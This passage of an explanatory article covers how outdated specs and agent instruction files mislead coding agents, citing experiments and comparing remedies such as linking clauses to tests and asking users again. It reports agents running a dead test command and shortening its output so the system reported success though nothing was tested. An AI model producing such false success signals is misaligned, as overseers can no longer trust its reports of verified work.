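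Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file reversed the result. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. In another 160 runs with this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code. But the researchers had decided in advance that the file, not the code, was outdated. In the project that was removing MUI, the same sentence could lead an agent to add more MUI. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is useful whether the file or the code is wrong.

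The damage from outdated commands is harder to see. For *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects' instruction files and tested each line as it was, corrected and removed. Two models fixed bugs under these conditions, in 732 runs across 22 tasks. One project's file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and agents ran it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents often shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. As a result, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs.

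The agents usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark that measured only success would show no problem. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run, or a third more, with the outdated command than with the corrected one. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so later sessions would hit the same problem. The other two outdated lines did no detectable harm, and agents never followed one of them because their tasks didn't require it.

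### Remedies

The remedies that practitioners and researchers propose address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Implementation drift | Spec decay | D and C agree, but W differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update specs with each change | No effect | Prevents it if someone finds every affected spec | No effect |
| Link clauses to code and tests | Finds it where a test covers the clause | Can flag a clause when its code changes | Misses it |
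| Schedule checks by an agent | Finds some cases | Finds some cases | Misses it |
| Delete specs after use | Removes the evidence | Prevents it | No effect |
| Ask the user again | Finds it if the user sees what the code does | Finds it if the user sees the document | Finds it |

**Updating specs with each change.** An update that isn't made with the code change may not be made for a long time. Ghimire and Damian found 1,151 references to files or folders that had become outdated. Developers or agents removed or corrected 61% of these, most often in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% were still there at the end of the study, when they had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

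Descriptions of behaviour are harder to keep up to date than file names. A search for the old folder name finds every mention of it, but a search for the cancellation rule may not find the reminder email connected to it. *The Spec Growth Engine*, described below, is one attempt to record such connections.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a more radical version, which is a form of spec-as-source development. If nobody edits the code directly, the spec can't fall behind the code. But any mistake in the spec carries over into every new version of the code, and the agent can still depart from the spec when generating it.

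**Linking clauses to code and tests.** *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a method that blocks work while the spec and code don't match. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), an ordinary program checks every commit to confirm, for example, that each file belongs to some part of the spec and that every part marked as done has test evidence. Unlike a language model, the program gives the same result each time. The club could link its cancellation clause to the fee function and the reminder email, so that a change to either would prompt someone to reread the clause.

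Someone has to create those links and keep them correct. The published tests of the system used small tasks, so the effort this takes in a large project is unknown. The links also can't show whether the club still wants the rule.

Teams can schedule an agent to compare prose with code, which an ordinary program can't do. Agarwal and colleagues report that practitioners found such checks costly and unreliable, and one said a verification command worked about half the time. Ambiguous specs make the task harder. If the club's spec still read "up to a day before they play", an agent could truthfully report that either of two different programs satisfied it.

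Simpler warnings take less effort. Treude and Baltes' search for vanished names can run automatically with every change, although someone has to sort out the false alarms. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a tool that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed without its spec. At least twice in that project, outdated documents had led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. Any of these checks should report a disagreement to a person and leave the files alone, since an automatic repair may change the file that was correct.

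Deleting a spec once the code exists prevents later agents from relying on it after it goes out of date. But if the agent mistakenly wrote 12 hours into the code, deleting the spec removes the written evidence that the club wanted 24.

Experiments with instructions suggest that a missing rule is better than a wrong one but worse than a correct one. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents could learn coding rules from a written standard and from existing code. Mehtiyev and colleagues report that the agents chose the preferred design in every decision when the standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard prescribed a worse design. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' own experiment, Sonnet needed as many tool calls when the test command was deleted as when it was outdated, because it had to work out how to run the tests. A team that discards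 its specs can reduce the loss by keeping the acceptance tests, as some practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues they do.

**Asking the user again** is the only remedy on the list that can reveal a change in W while D and C still agree. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each decision record includes an observable event that should prompt a review. For the club, the event might be courts standing empty on three Saturdays in a month, after which the volunteer would consult the committee. A review on a fixed date, such as the start of each season, would also catch changes that nobody had predicted.

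Asking the committee to review every requirement would waste most of its attention. If one of the club's 50 requirements changes each month, as in the earlier calculation, a review every three months would find about three changes. The volunteer could instead ask only about rules that cost members money or are hard to reverse.

The question should also describe what the software has been doing, because a committee that sees only the spec can't notice that the code differs from it. The committee could judge the rule by its results if it were asked, "Fourteen members paid for late cancellations last month, and nine of those courts stayed empty. Is 24 hours still right?" Nobody appears to have tested how often to ask users such questions, or whether users still answer carefully after the first few rounds.
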